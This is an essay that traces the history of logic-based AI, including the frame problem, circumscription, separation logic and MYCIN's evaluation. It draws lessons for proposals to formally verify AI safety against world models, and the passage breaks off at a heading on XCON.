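# What the Decline of Logic-Based AI Implies for Formally Verified AI Safety

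## Logic-based AI, its decline, and formal verification

Logic-based AI, or logicist AI, is the programme of building intelligence by writing knowledge as sentences in a formal logic and inferring from them what to do. It was one of the leading schools of artificial intelligence from the late 1950s to the late 1980s, when systems that learn from data began to replace it. Formal verification uses much of the same mathematics for the narrower purpose of proving that a piece of hardware or software has a stated property, and it never went through the same decline. Some researchers now hope to use it to make advanced AI safe, which raises the question of whether they will face the same problems that led to the decline of logic-based AI.

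### McCarthy's advice taker

Logic-based AI goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958). The advice taker would store declarative sentences, and a user could improve it by telling it something new, without knowing how it worked inside. Changing an ordinary program, which is a list of commands, requires that knowledge. McCarthy's eventual aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do, but he thought a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it for itself.

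His worked example is a trip to the airport. A man is sitting at his desk at home, and his car is at home too. Cut down to the first leg of the journey, the reasoning goes like this:

- Facts: at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), walkable(home)
- Rule: if a place is walkable and I am at one spot in it, I can walk to any other spot in it
- Derived action: do(go(desk, car, walking))

The full version has sixteen premises and eight derived propositions. One premise states the goal, want(at(I, airport)). Others cover what driving requires and how two actions combine into a plan. Under the last premise, if the present situation allows a sequence of actions that leads to something wanted, the program should do the first action. Once the program derives a sentence that begins with "do", it carries out the action.

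McCarthy kept to this idea for decades. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy will reach its goal. McCarthy (1987), in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, was still describing programs of this kind.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the proposal as soon as he heard it. Bar-Hillel, Selfridge and McCarthy's *Discussion of the Paper* (1958) records his objections, including his remark that it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that a taxi might be cheaper, that the man might do better to cancel his flight, and that the example ignored time. Above all, he doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into those that matter for a given problem and those that don't. McCarthy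 granted that the model was too simple for practical use. He expected, though, that it already contained all the conceptual difficulties and that whoever solved them at this small scale could easily add complexity, but he turned out to be mostly wrong.

Another of McCarthy's remarks in the same exchange has held up better. He said he meant the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises, and that the program was supposed to derive "walk to the car", not "I am at the airport". A flat tyre would make the deduction useless without refuting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) similarly contrasts mathematical proofs, which must cover every contingency, with planning a drive to the airport, where one can reasonably ignore earthquakes and meteor strikes.

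### The decline

Logic-based AI suffered its first major setback in Britain. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field, and his survey appeared with other researchers' comments in the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). Lighthill, who had spent two months on the question, singled out one general cause of disappointment, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine the items in a knowledge base grows far faster than the knowledge base does. If twenty rules apply at each step of an argument, there are about ten trillion possible sequences for a ten-step proof, and doubling the number of rules raises that to about ten quadrillion. Lighthill concluded that purely logical methods had failed because of this explosion, and that programs worked only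 when their programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem.

McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" was their usual word for a device that reduces it. He conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

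Accounts differ on how much damage this did. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates a first "AI winter" from the mid-1970s to 1980 and attributes it to the failure of logic to scale to real problems or to represent their richness. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s and that the first winter never happened. Whichever account is right, researchers put less effort into powerful general reasoning and more into writing down knowledge.

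That shift produced expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and they brought a commercial boom. Most expert systems were not theorem provers, but like the advice taker, they separated a body of written knowledge from the engine that draws inferences from it. Senator reports estimates of about a billion dollars in commercial investment for 1985 alone.

Getting rules out of people was harder than it looked, because they could do a task without being able to explain how. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, another column in Communications of the ACM, describes how early AI teachers told students to build character-recognition programs by asking human readers how they tell an 8 from a B. The rules that readers proposed consistently failed in tests.

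The AI market began to decline around 1987. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the US military's research agency, abandoned its flagship autonomous land vehicle project, and its leadership moved computing research towards high-performance numerical work. Cheap general-purpose workstations overtook the specialised machines that companies had bought to run AI software. By then customers had found that expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of their knowledge, could not learn, handled uncertainty badly and were expensive to maintain.

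Statistical learning had been developing elsewhere, as Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* recounts. From the 1970s on, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek used large bodies of text to estimate how likely one word is to follow another, and used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. The group ignored what seemed a good argument from AI researchers that a computer needs knowledge to handle language. "Time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana" look alike but have different grammar, and the researchers thought only a system that knows that fruit flies exist, and time flies don't, could tell which is which. The IBM group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of five thousand words. By about 1992 statistical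 parsing had pushed hand-written rules out of the mainstream of language research.

Two publications from those years mark the wider change. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train neural networks with several layers, and in 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on reasoning with networks of probabilities. Logicians had also been working on uncertainty, with logics that let a program withdraw a conclusion when given a new fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilities were clearly the better tool for many applications by the end of the 1980s. Neural networks, however, stayed marginal until the 2010s.

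### What did not decline

Logic did well outside AI in the same years. Communications of the ACM notes that no work in AI won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, between 1995 and 2010. In that period, Amir Pnueli won it in 1996 for introducing temporal logic into program verification, and Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis won it in 2007 for model checking. A model checker searches every state a design can reach for forbidden ones. Theorem provers, which search for proofs or check proofs people have written, also kept improving.

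The most striking case is the satisfiability solver. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, which is the combinatorial explosion in its purest form. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes SAT as both the embodiment of worst-case hardness and, since a breakthrough around the millennium, an essential practical tool. According to Fichte's *Modern SAT Solving*, formulas in the first solver competition, in 1991, had at most 215 variables, and formulas now have up to 15 or 20 million.

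So the explosion was not fatal in itself. It probably helps that solvers have an easier task than the advice taker did. People give them questions already stated in exact form, often about circuits or programs, which are themselves formal objects. McCarthy's program had to select its own premises from its entire store of knowledge about the world.

### What a verification proof covers

Formal verification means proving by mathematics, usually with a machine checking the proof, that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. The formal statement of that property is the specification. Here is a very small program, which computes the size of a number without its sign:

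    if x < 0 then return −x
    else return x

A specification for it might be that, for every whole number x, the result is not negative and equals either x or −x. The proof has two cases. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is positive. Otherwise it returns x, which is zero or more. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. The specification needs both conditions, because a program that always returned 0 would satisfy the first.

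If the program runs on a computer that stores numbers in 32 bits, it can only handle numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number has no positive counterpart, and on most machines negating it returns the same negative number. The program therefore breaks its specification on one input out of 4.3 billion, and a million random tests would have roughly one chance in four thousand of hitting it. The proof is correct, but it was about all whole numbers, and the computer can represent only finitely many.

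An engineer can fix this with a better model. She describes 32-bit arithmetic exactly and uses a SAT solver to check whether any 32-bit x makes the result negative. The solver returns the one input that does. If she then adds the assumption that x is never that number, the solver reports that no such input exists, which proves that the result is never negative for any other 32-bit x.

The first attempt lacked soundness. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and a model is sound if it never rules out something that can happen. The whole-number model was unsound because it ruled out the wrap-around at the bottom of the range, which does happen.

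A system is complete if it can derive everything that is true. A sound system may be incomplete. For example, a checker that records only whether each number is positive, negative or zero never proves anything false, but it cannot prove that 5 − 5 is zero, because subtracting one positive number from another can give a result of any sign. For safety, an incomplete checker, which raises false alarms or gives up, is much better than an unsound one, which gives false assurance. Early optimism about theorem proving drew on the completeness theorem of first-order logic, which guarantees a proof for every consequence of a set of axioms but puts no useful limit on how long the search for that proof may take.

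The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For the repaired program, this includes the checking software, the two-part specification, the description of 32-bit arithmetic, the assumption about x, and the assumption that the compiler and chip behave as described. Verification moves trust from the program to these things, which is a gain when they are smaller or better understood than the program. The trusted base of the airport plan is McCarthy's sixteen premises and the assumption that they leave out nothing important about taxis, traffic or tyres.

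### Six explanations of the decline

The history above supports at least six explanations of why logic-based AI lost its place:

1. Knowledge written by hand does not scale to the amount that intelligent behaviour needs.
2. Systems fail abruptly, often without warning, outside the cases that their authors wrote down, a weakness known as brittleness.
3. Nobody can list all the effects and non-effects of an action (the non-effects give rise to what researchers call the frame problem).
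4. Inference is too slow in languages expressive enough to describe the everyday world.
5. A proof concerns a model and not the world.
6. Learning from data overtakes structure that people build by hand, once data and computing power are plentiful.

These explanations are compatible, and probably all partly true, but they have different consequences for verification. The progress of SAT solvers is very good news if logic-based AI declined mainly because inference was slow, but faster solvers won't help if the main cause was the gap between model and world.

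The question has become practical because, since 2023, researchers have proposed checking mathematically that an AI system's actions meet a safety specification. The check is relative to a world model, which is a formal description of what can happen in the system's surroundings as a result of those actions. Since 2024 these proposals have been known as Guaranteed Safe AI. None of these researchers wants to bring back the advice taker, and the AI under control would normally be a learned one. But a person or program again has to describe part of the world in a formal language, and the proof doesn't cover any possible event that the description omits.

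## The frame problem and proofs about what an action leaves unchanged

Anyone who describes an action in logic has to state what it changes and, less obviously, what it leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem in 1969, when they tried to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it.

### The situation calculus

They wrote the proof in a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write one down in full, so a program only ever has some facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p carries out action σ in situation s. Here is their rule for opening a safe, sf, with a key, k:

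    has(p, k, s) and fits(k, sf) and at(p, sf, s)
        → open(sf, result(p, opens(sf, k), s))

In words, if a person is at the safe and has a key that fits it, the safe is open after that person uses the key.

The telephone plan has two steps, looking up the number and dialling it. The premises are that the caller has a telephone and a telephone book, that the other person is listed and at home, that anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it, and that dialling the number of someone who is at home starts a conversation. These premises don't imply that the plan leads to a conversation, because they don't rule out that looking up the number makes the telephone vanish or sends the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes had to add that, after the lookup, the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home. They called these additions "quite ad hoc".

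Such additions are called frame axioms. The problem is that an author may need nearly m × n of them for m actions and n fluents. For example, a warehouse robot with 100 actions in a world of 1,000 fluents has 100,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes five fluents, 500 of those pairs describe changes, and the other 99,500 each need a frame axiom. Each new fluent adds up to 100 more.

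Two related problems came up alongside this one, and people often run all three together:

- The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect.
- The ramification problem is how to state an action's indirect effects. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard also moves any spoon that is in the cup.
- The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions under which an action has its normal effect. McCarthy and Hayes gave seven ways for the telephone call to fail, including a torn-out page, an inked-out number and a sudden incapacity at the other end, and remarked that they could think of as many more as they wished.

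A solution to the frame problem can worsen the ramification problem, which is the problem of representing an action's indirect effects. Suppose a cup in a cupboard has a spoon in it. If a program assumes that taking the cup out changes only the cup's position, it will wrongly infer that the spoon is still in the cupboard.

### Assuming that nothing else changes

The obvious remedy is a general rule, called the common sense law of inertia, that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. A program that had concluded that the colour would stay the same needs to drop that conclusion when the paint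 is added to its premises.

Researchers call reasoning of this kind non-monotonic. McCarthy and Hayes sketched a version in 1969, with an operator called "normally", and warned that it might prove useless. By 1980 there were three developed versions: McCarthy's circumscription, Raymond Reiter's default logic, and a non-monotonic logic by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle.

Circumscription keeps exceptions to a minimum. Under one axiom, a fact persists through an event unless it is "abnormal" with respect to that event. Many histories may satisfy the axioms, and each is called a model. Circumscription considers only the minimal models, where a model is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

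Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this out on a story with three events, which became famous as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots a person with it. Four axioms describe the story:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After any loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the person dead, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shooting.
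4. A fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

The intended conclusion is that the person dies. There turn out to be two minimal models:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | shooting ends "alive" |
| Unintended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | waiting ends "loaded" |

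If the gun is still loaded at the moment of the shot, "alive" is abnormal by axiom 3. If it isn't, then it stopped being loaded during the wait, and axiom 4 permits that only if "loaded" is abnormal with respect to waiting. So every model contains at least one of these two abnormalities, and a model that contains just one of them, whichever it is, is minimal. Circumscription therefore doesn't determine whether the person is alive or dead at the end of the story.

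Nobody who wrote these axioms would have expected a gun to unload itself. Hanks and McDermott showed that the same thing happens in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own, and they traced it to the direction of reasoning. Someone who reasons forward in time, assuming at each step that things stay normal, gets the intended history, but someone who assumes that the person survives the shot and reasons backward gets the history in which the gun unloads itself. The logics had no way to prefer the earlier assumption to the later one.

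Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, already had a repair, a logic that puts abnormalities as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott agreed that this gives the right answer here, but pointed out that if several years passed between the waiting and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also thought such repairs defeated the purpose, which was to find one simple extension of logic that would produce sensible conclusions in any domain. Now a person had to work out separately which conclusions were sensible and then find an axiom that produced them. Such axioms, they wrote, "usually wind up as hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". In a note written after reading their report, McCarthy (1986) conceded that circumscription combined with the abnormality theories of the day did not always do what was wanted, and said it was not yet clear which of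 the two needed to change.

This failure was fairly benign, because the logic proved less than its users wanted but nothing false. But anyone who wants to rely on such a system should worry that experts wrote axioms that looked obviously right, and that it took careful analysis to find out what followed from four of them.

### Listing every cause of change

Other researchers got rid of defaults. Andrew Haas proposed replacing frame axioms with axioms about which actions could explain a change. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) gives the example of a robot that holds an object in one situation but not in the next. The axiom is that the robot must have put the object down in between. If the robot did anything else, ordinary deduction shows that it still holds the object.

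In 1991 Reiter turned this idea into a general recipe, in a paper whose title calls it "a simple solution (sometimes)". Each fluent gets one successor state axiom, of this form:

    F is true after action a  if and only if
        a makes F true,
        or F was true before and a does not make F false

For the shooting story, with an "unload" action added, the axioms are:

    loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load, or (loaded(s) and a ≠ unload)
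    alive(result(a, s))  ↔ alive(s) and not (a = shoot and loaded(s))

Loading makes the gun loaded. Waiting is not unloading, so the gun is still loaded after the wait. Shooting then leaves the person no longer alive. This is plain classical deduction, and the history in which the gun unloads itself contradicts the axiom for "loaded". The warehouse robot now needs 1,000 axioms, one per fluent, which together cover the 500 real effects. The 99,500 frame axioms are no longer needed, because the words "only if" rule out any change that the axioms don't list.

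Those words assume that the author has listed every cause of change. If a thief can also empty the gun, the axiom for "loaded" is false, but a prover that uses it will still validly derive that the person dies. Reiter's axiom treats "nothing else happened" as a fact, whereas circumscription treated it as a guess that new information could overturn.

Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999) distinguishes the problem of writing down an action's non-effects from the problem of inferring them efficiently. Successor state axioms solve only the first. To determine what is true after twenty actions, a program may have to carry each fluent through all twenty steps, even if none of the actions affects it.

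Indirect effects also cause difficulties. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, describes the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether astronauts could still manoeuvre the Space Shuttle if several parts of its steering system had failed. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch, and its other effects follow from rules about wires and valves. Listing explanations for every change in such a system is not straightforward. The programmers went back to a default that Reiter had proposed in 1980, under which a fact persists if it is consistent to assume that it does. Hanks and McDermott had cast doubt on defaults in general without testing this one. By 2001, Reiter's default was running efficiently on software that borrowed ideas from satisfiability solvers.

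Logic-based AI solved the frame problem in its narrow form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "more-or-less solved". The solution suited the Shuttle's steering system because engineers had designed every wire and valve in it and had drawings of them all.

### McDermott's change of mind and the problem of relevance

The solutions came too late to keep every logicist committed to the approach. McDermott had been a prominent one, and his *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982) gave a logical account of how facts persist. His *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) attacked the position he had previously shared with McCarthy, Hayes and others, as Reichgelt (1987) noted in a review. According to *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (Doyle, 1987), McDermott rejected the views that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking.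 Doyle, who had invented a non-monotonic logic with McDermott seven years earlier, largely agreed with him.

Others were less impressed by McDermott's critique. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, brought up the disillusioned Communist who is fiercer than any born conservative, but conceded that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type. McCarthy (1986), in *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, thought some of the difficulties McDermott raised were real and others imaginary. He added some of his own and remained optimistic, but admitted that solving them all might take a long time.

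Meanwhile, philosophers had begun using the term "frame problem" for a broader problem. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs about the world can keep them roughly accurate when it acts. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider after an action. A robot with as many beliefs as a person can't check them all every time it moves an arm.

Most AI programs dealt with this by what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program updates the facts it has identified as changed and leaves the rest as they were. This is quick, but the robot with the cup will fail to update its facts about the spoon and has no way to detect the omission. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

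It is hard to make the robot consider only what is relevant, because what is relevant depends on the context. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. Hubert Dreyfus argued that a programmer who writes rules for relevance in each context will also need rules for recognising the context, which depend on a broader context, and so on without end. Fodor added that we cannot limit in advance what could turn out to be relevant to what.

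Fodor also questioned the law of inertia, the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The law is plausible only with a sensible choice of properties, and it is hard to say in general what makes a choice sensible.

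It is debatable how much of this bears on McCarthy and Hayes's problem. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) considers the philosophical objections only superficially related to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers who want to build useful programs rather than minds like ours can ignore Fodor and Dreyfus.

That seems right for a program that makes tea, and I doubt it is right for one that has to be provably safe.

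The best answer to Fodor and Dreyfus is that people also overlook consequences of their actions and manage well enough. An agent can get by like that because it can notice the spoon later and pick it up. Someone who offers a guarantee can't use this answer, since the guarantee is supposed to hold in the cases that people overlook. A verifier escapes the regress of contexts only because a person has decided beforehand which fluents the world model contains, and that person then has to answer Fodor's question of when to stop thinking.

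### How program verification solved the problem

People who prove things about programs also face the frame problem. They commonly write specifications in the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true afterwards. If C is a procedure that adds money to one bank account, Q gives the new balance of that account. Anyone proving something about a program that calls the procedure also needs to know that the other ten thousand balances haven't changed.

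One remedy is a "modifies" clause, which lists everything a procedure may change. The verifier checks the procedure's code against the list, and every caller can then assume that everything else stays the same. McCarthy (1987) used a similar idea to defend logic against McDermott. If each event in a sequence modifies only fluents in some set A, then so does the whole sequence, and the argument is short however long the sequence is.

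A modifies clause resembles the list of causes in a successor state axiom, but a verifier can check the clause against the code. If the code assigns to anything the clause omits, the proof fails. Nobody can run a similar check on a list of the things that might unload a gun.

Pointers make it harder to prove what an action leaves unchanged. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of a memory cell, and two pointers may hold the same address. McCarthy and Hayes had suggested treating actions like assignment statements in the programming language ALGOL, which change one variable and leave the others alone. But writing to a cell through one pointer also changes what the program finds through any other pointer that holds the same address. According to O'Hearn's *Separation Logic* (2019), proofs about programs with pointers were an unsolved problem for decades.

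Separation logic, which O'Hearn developed with John Reynolds and others, deals with it by adding a new kind of "and". The formula x ↦ 0 means that x points to a cell containing 0. The formula x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 0 means that x points to a cell containing 0 and, separately, y points to a cell containing 0, so the two cells must be different. The central rule of the logic is the frame rule, which its inventors named after the frame problem in AI:

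    if    {P} C {Q}
    then  {P ∗ F} C {Q ∗ F}

Here F describes any other part of memory, and the rule holds as long as C does not modify a variable that F mentions. The lecture notes *Software Specification* give an example with two cells. Suppose someone has proved that writing 2 to the cell at x turns x ↦ 0 into x ↦ 2. By the frame rule, the same command turns y ↦ 0 ∗ x ↦ 0 into y ↦ 0 ∗ x ↦ 2. The original proof did not have to mention y, and the same step works for a million other cells.

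O'Hearn's larger example is a program that deletes a tree of linked records by deleting the left branch, then the right branch, then the root. Proving it correct requires knowing that deleting the left branch doesn't change the right one. The specification is only that the program starts with a tree and ends with empty memory. The frame rule lets one infer from this that the right branch is unchanged. Without the rule, the specification would need something like frame axioms.

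This use of "everything else stays the same" rests on a theorem about the programming language, not on a default. A proof of {P} C {Q} in separation logic guarantees that C, started in a part of memory that satisfies P, touches only that part and any cells it newly allocates. New information about the rest of memory can't overturn this conclusion.

The method has worked very well. The citation for the 2016 Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, describes the problems of pointers and shared memory as "elegantly and efficiently solved". Each month, Facebook's program analyser Infer, which is based on separation logic, catches thousands of bugs before the code reaches users. Other groups have used the logic in proofs about a file system and an operating-system kernel. But Meyer (2015), in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, still counted framing among the most vexing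 open problems in verifying object-oriented programs, where objects refer to one another in complicated ways. He proposed having software work out what each routine changes, so that programmers would not have to write it down.

Proofs about what a program leaves unchanged are possible because a computer's memory is a finite set of numbered cells, and the definition of the programming language fixes which cells each command can access. These proofs still describe an idealised memory. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which it never accessed. A chemical plant has neither numbered cells nor a language definition that limits what each action can affect.

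### A tank with a valve that nobody listed

A small invented example shows the choices this leaves for a proof about the physical world. A tank holds 100 litres. Every minute a controller either fills it, which adds 10 litres, or drains it, which removes 10. The specification is that the level never goes above 100. The controller fills if the level is 90 or less and drains otherwise. An old cleaning valve also lets in 3 litres a minute, and the engineer who writes the world model doesn't know about it.

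Suppose she assumes that whatever she has not listed stays fixed. Her world model is then a successor state axiom for the level:

    next level = level + 10   if the controller fills
    next level = level − 10   if the controller drains

The proof is easy. If the level is 90 or less, filling raises it to at most 100. If the level is between 90 and 100, draining lowers it to at most 90. So a tank that starts within its limit always stays within it, and the verifier accepts the proof.

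The real tank gains 13 litres a minute when it fills and loses only 7 when it drains. If it starts at 60 litres, the levels at the end of each minute are 73, 86, 99, 92, 85, 98, 91, 84, 97, 90 and 103. It overflows in the eleventh minute, so a ten-minute test would not have revealed the problem. The model was unsound because it ruled out the inflow from the valve.

The engineer could instead have used a non-monotonic logic, with a default that the level changes only through known causes. The program would then conclude that the tank is safe, and would withdraw that conclusion once someone added the valve to its premises. This suits a planner, which has to act on the information it has and can revise its plan. But it doesn't guarantee safety, because until someone adds the valve, the program's conclusion is as false as the engineer's.

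At the other extreme, she could let unlisted influences change the level by any amount. This model is an overapproximation, meaning it allows every behaviour the real system can show and some that it can't. It is sound but useless, because it allows the level to jump to 500 litres while the tank is draining, so no controller can pass, even one that never fills the tank.

The useful course is to put a limit on the unlisted influences. Say she assumes that together they raise the level by at most 4 litres a minute:

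    next level ≤ level + 10 + 4   if the controller fills
    next level ≤ level − 10 + 4   if the controller drains

The verifier now rejects the original rule, since filling from 90 could bring the level to 104, so she lowers the threshold from 90 to 86. Filling from 86 or less brings the level to at most 100, and draining from between 86 and 100 brings it to at most 94. The proof succeeds, and this time its conclusion is true of the real tank, because 3 litres a minute is within the limit. She still doesn't know that the valve exists, but if she finds out later, she won't have to withdraw any of her claims.

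With a bound of b litres a minute, the threshold has to be 90 − b, so the more she allows for, the emptier she has to keep the tank. Above 10 litres a minute no rule works, because water can come in faster than the drain removes it.

The conclusion now depends on whether the bound is true, and logic can't settle that. She might argue that every pipe near the tank branches off one narrow main, which can't deliver more than 4 litres a minute beyond what the controller's own pump supplies. This is much better than having to list every valve, because a single measurement covers even the valves nobody remembers. She also needs to know less to set a limit than to assign a probability. McCarthy and Hayes objected in 1969 to attaching probabilities to every statement, partly because people don't ordinarily have the information to assign the numbers. Similarly, some Guaranteed Safe AI proposals use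 sets of possible probabilities, under the name Knightian uncertainty.

But the argument about the main doesn't cover a hose from the building next door. If a worker leaves one running into the tank at 12 litres a minute, the controller can start filling at 86 litres and end the minute at 108. The argument also doesn't cover a blocked drain, which is the qualification problem again. With the drain blocked and the old valve open, a tank at 95 litres overflows within two minutes while the controller keeps trying to empty it. A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with measurements. It could raise the alarm after the first minute, when the level is 98 litres and the model predicts at most 89, which would leave someone one minute to shut off the water.

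## MYCIN, XCON and Cyc: knowledge written by hand

The engineer with the tank had to write two equations and defend one bound. The builders of expert systems had to write far more because they wanted to capture what a specialist knows about a whole subject. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, then set out to write down common knowledge on every subject. These projects are the best evidence we have of how much work it takes to describe part of the world by hand, and of how a program behaves when given a case that its builders left out.

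### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN was an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A doctor often has to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work with incomplete evidence. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a version with 200 rules. Here is one of them, slightly reworded:

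    RULE037
    if    the organism's identity is not known with certainty
    and   its Gram stain is negative
    and   it is rod-shaped
    and   it is aerobic
    then  strong evidence (0.8) that it is one of the Enterobacteriaceae

The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a large family that includes E. coli.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To find an organism's family, it collected every rule with a conclusion about families and checked the conditions of each. If a condition was unresolved, it searched for other rules that could resolve it or prompted the doctor for the answer. The doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a piece of information, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

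The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). MYCIN's builders asked their medical experts how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew that the conditions were true. If h is the conclusion and e is the evidence, a positive certainty factor is roughly

    CF ≈ (P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. For example, if a doctor thought at first that the organism had a 30% chance of belonging to the family, a factor of 0.8 would remove 80% of the other 70 points and bring the chance to 86%.

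Often several rules support the same conclusion. When two of them have positive factors a and b, the combined factor is a + b(1 − a), as the University of Texas at Austin's *Certainty Factor Combination* explains. Factors of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.9, in whichever order MYCIN applies the rules. But the formula treats each rule as independent evidence, so five rules with a factor of 0.4 combine to 0.92 even if all five depend on the same fever.

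The theory behind these numbers was weak. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* proves that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. MYCIN's builders concede in *Major Lessons from This Work* that their attempt to derive the factors from probability theory was flawed. These flaws did little harm in practice, because MYCIN recommended drugs to cover several likely organisms at once and so didn't need a precise ranking, and because the experts turned out to need only four or five degrees of strength.

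Two more rules show how MYCIN then chose drugs. If the organism is Bacteroides, RULE060 recommends a list of five drugs, with clindamycin at the top. If the patient has meningitis, RULE145 excludes clindamycin and four other drugs. When MYCIN could not establish whether a rule's conditions were true, it ignored the rule. Ignoring RULE060 meant the doctor lost a recommendation, but ignoring RULE145 left clindamycin at the top of the list for a patient who might have had meningitis.

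### MYCIN against the doctors

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared the program with doctors in a blinded test. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then graded the prescriptions without knowing who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

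| Prescriber | Grades of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty member by only two grades out of 80, on only ten cases. This suggests it was about as good as Stanford's specialists, which is impressive for a few hundred rules. Nobody scored above 65%, partly because the graders often disagreed with one another.

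But every patient in the study had meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered in great detail, and MYCIN worked from a clinical summary that a person had prepared. So the study is good evidence about MYCIN's performance, but only within its field.

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, written by MYCIN's builders, gives mostly mundane reasons. Doctors were generally satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and would have seen little need for advice. To get it, they would have had to find a terminal, log in and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that were already on other computers at Stanford. When MYCIN's computer was busy, a consultation could have taken half an hour or an hour.

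The team stopped developing MYCIN in 1978, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made its rules badly out of date.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

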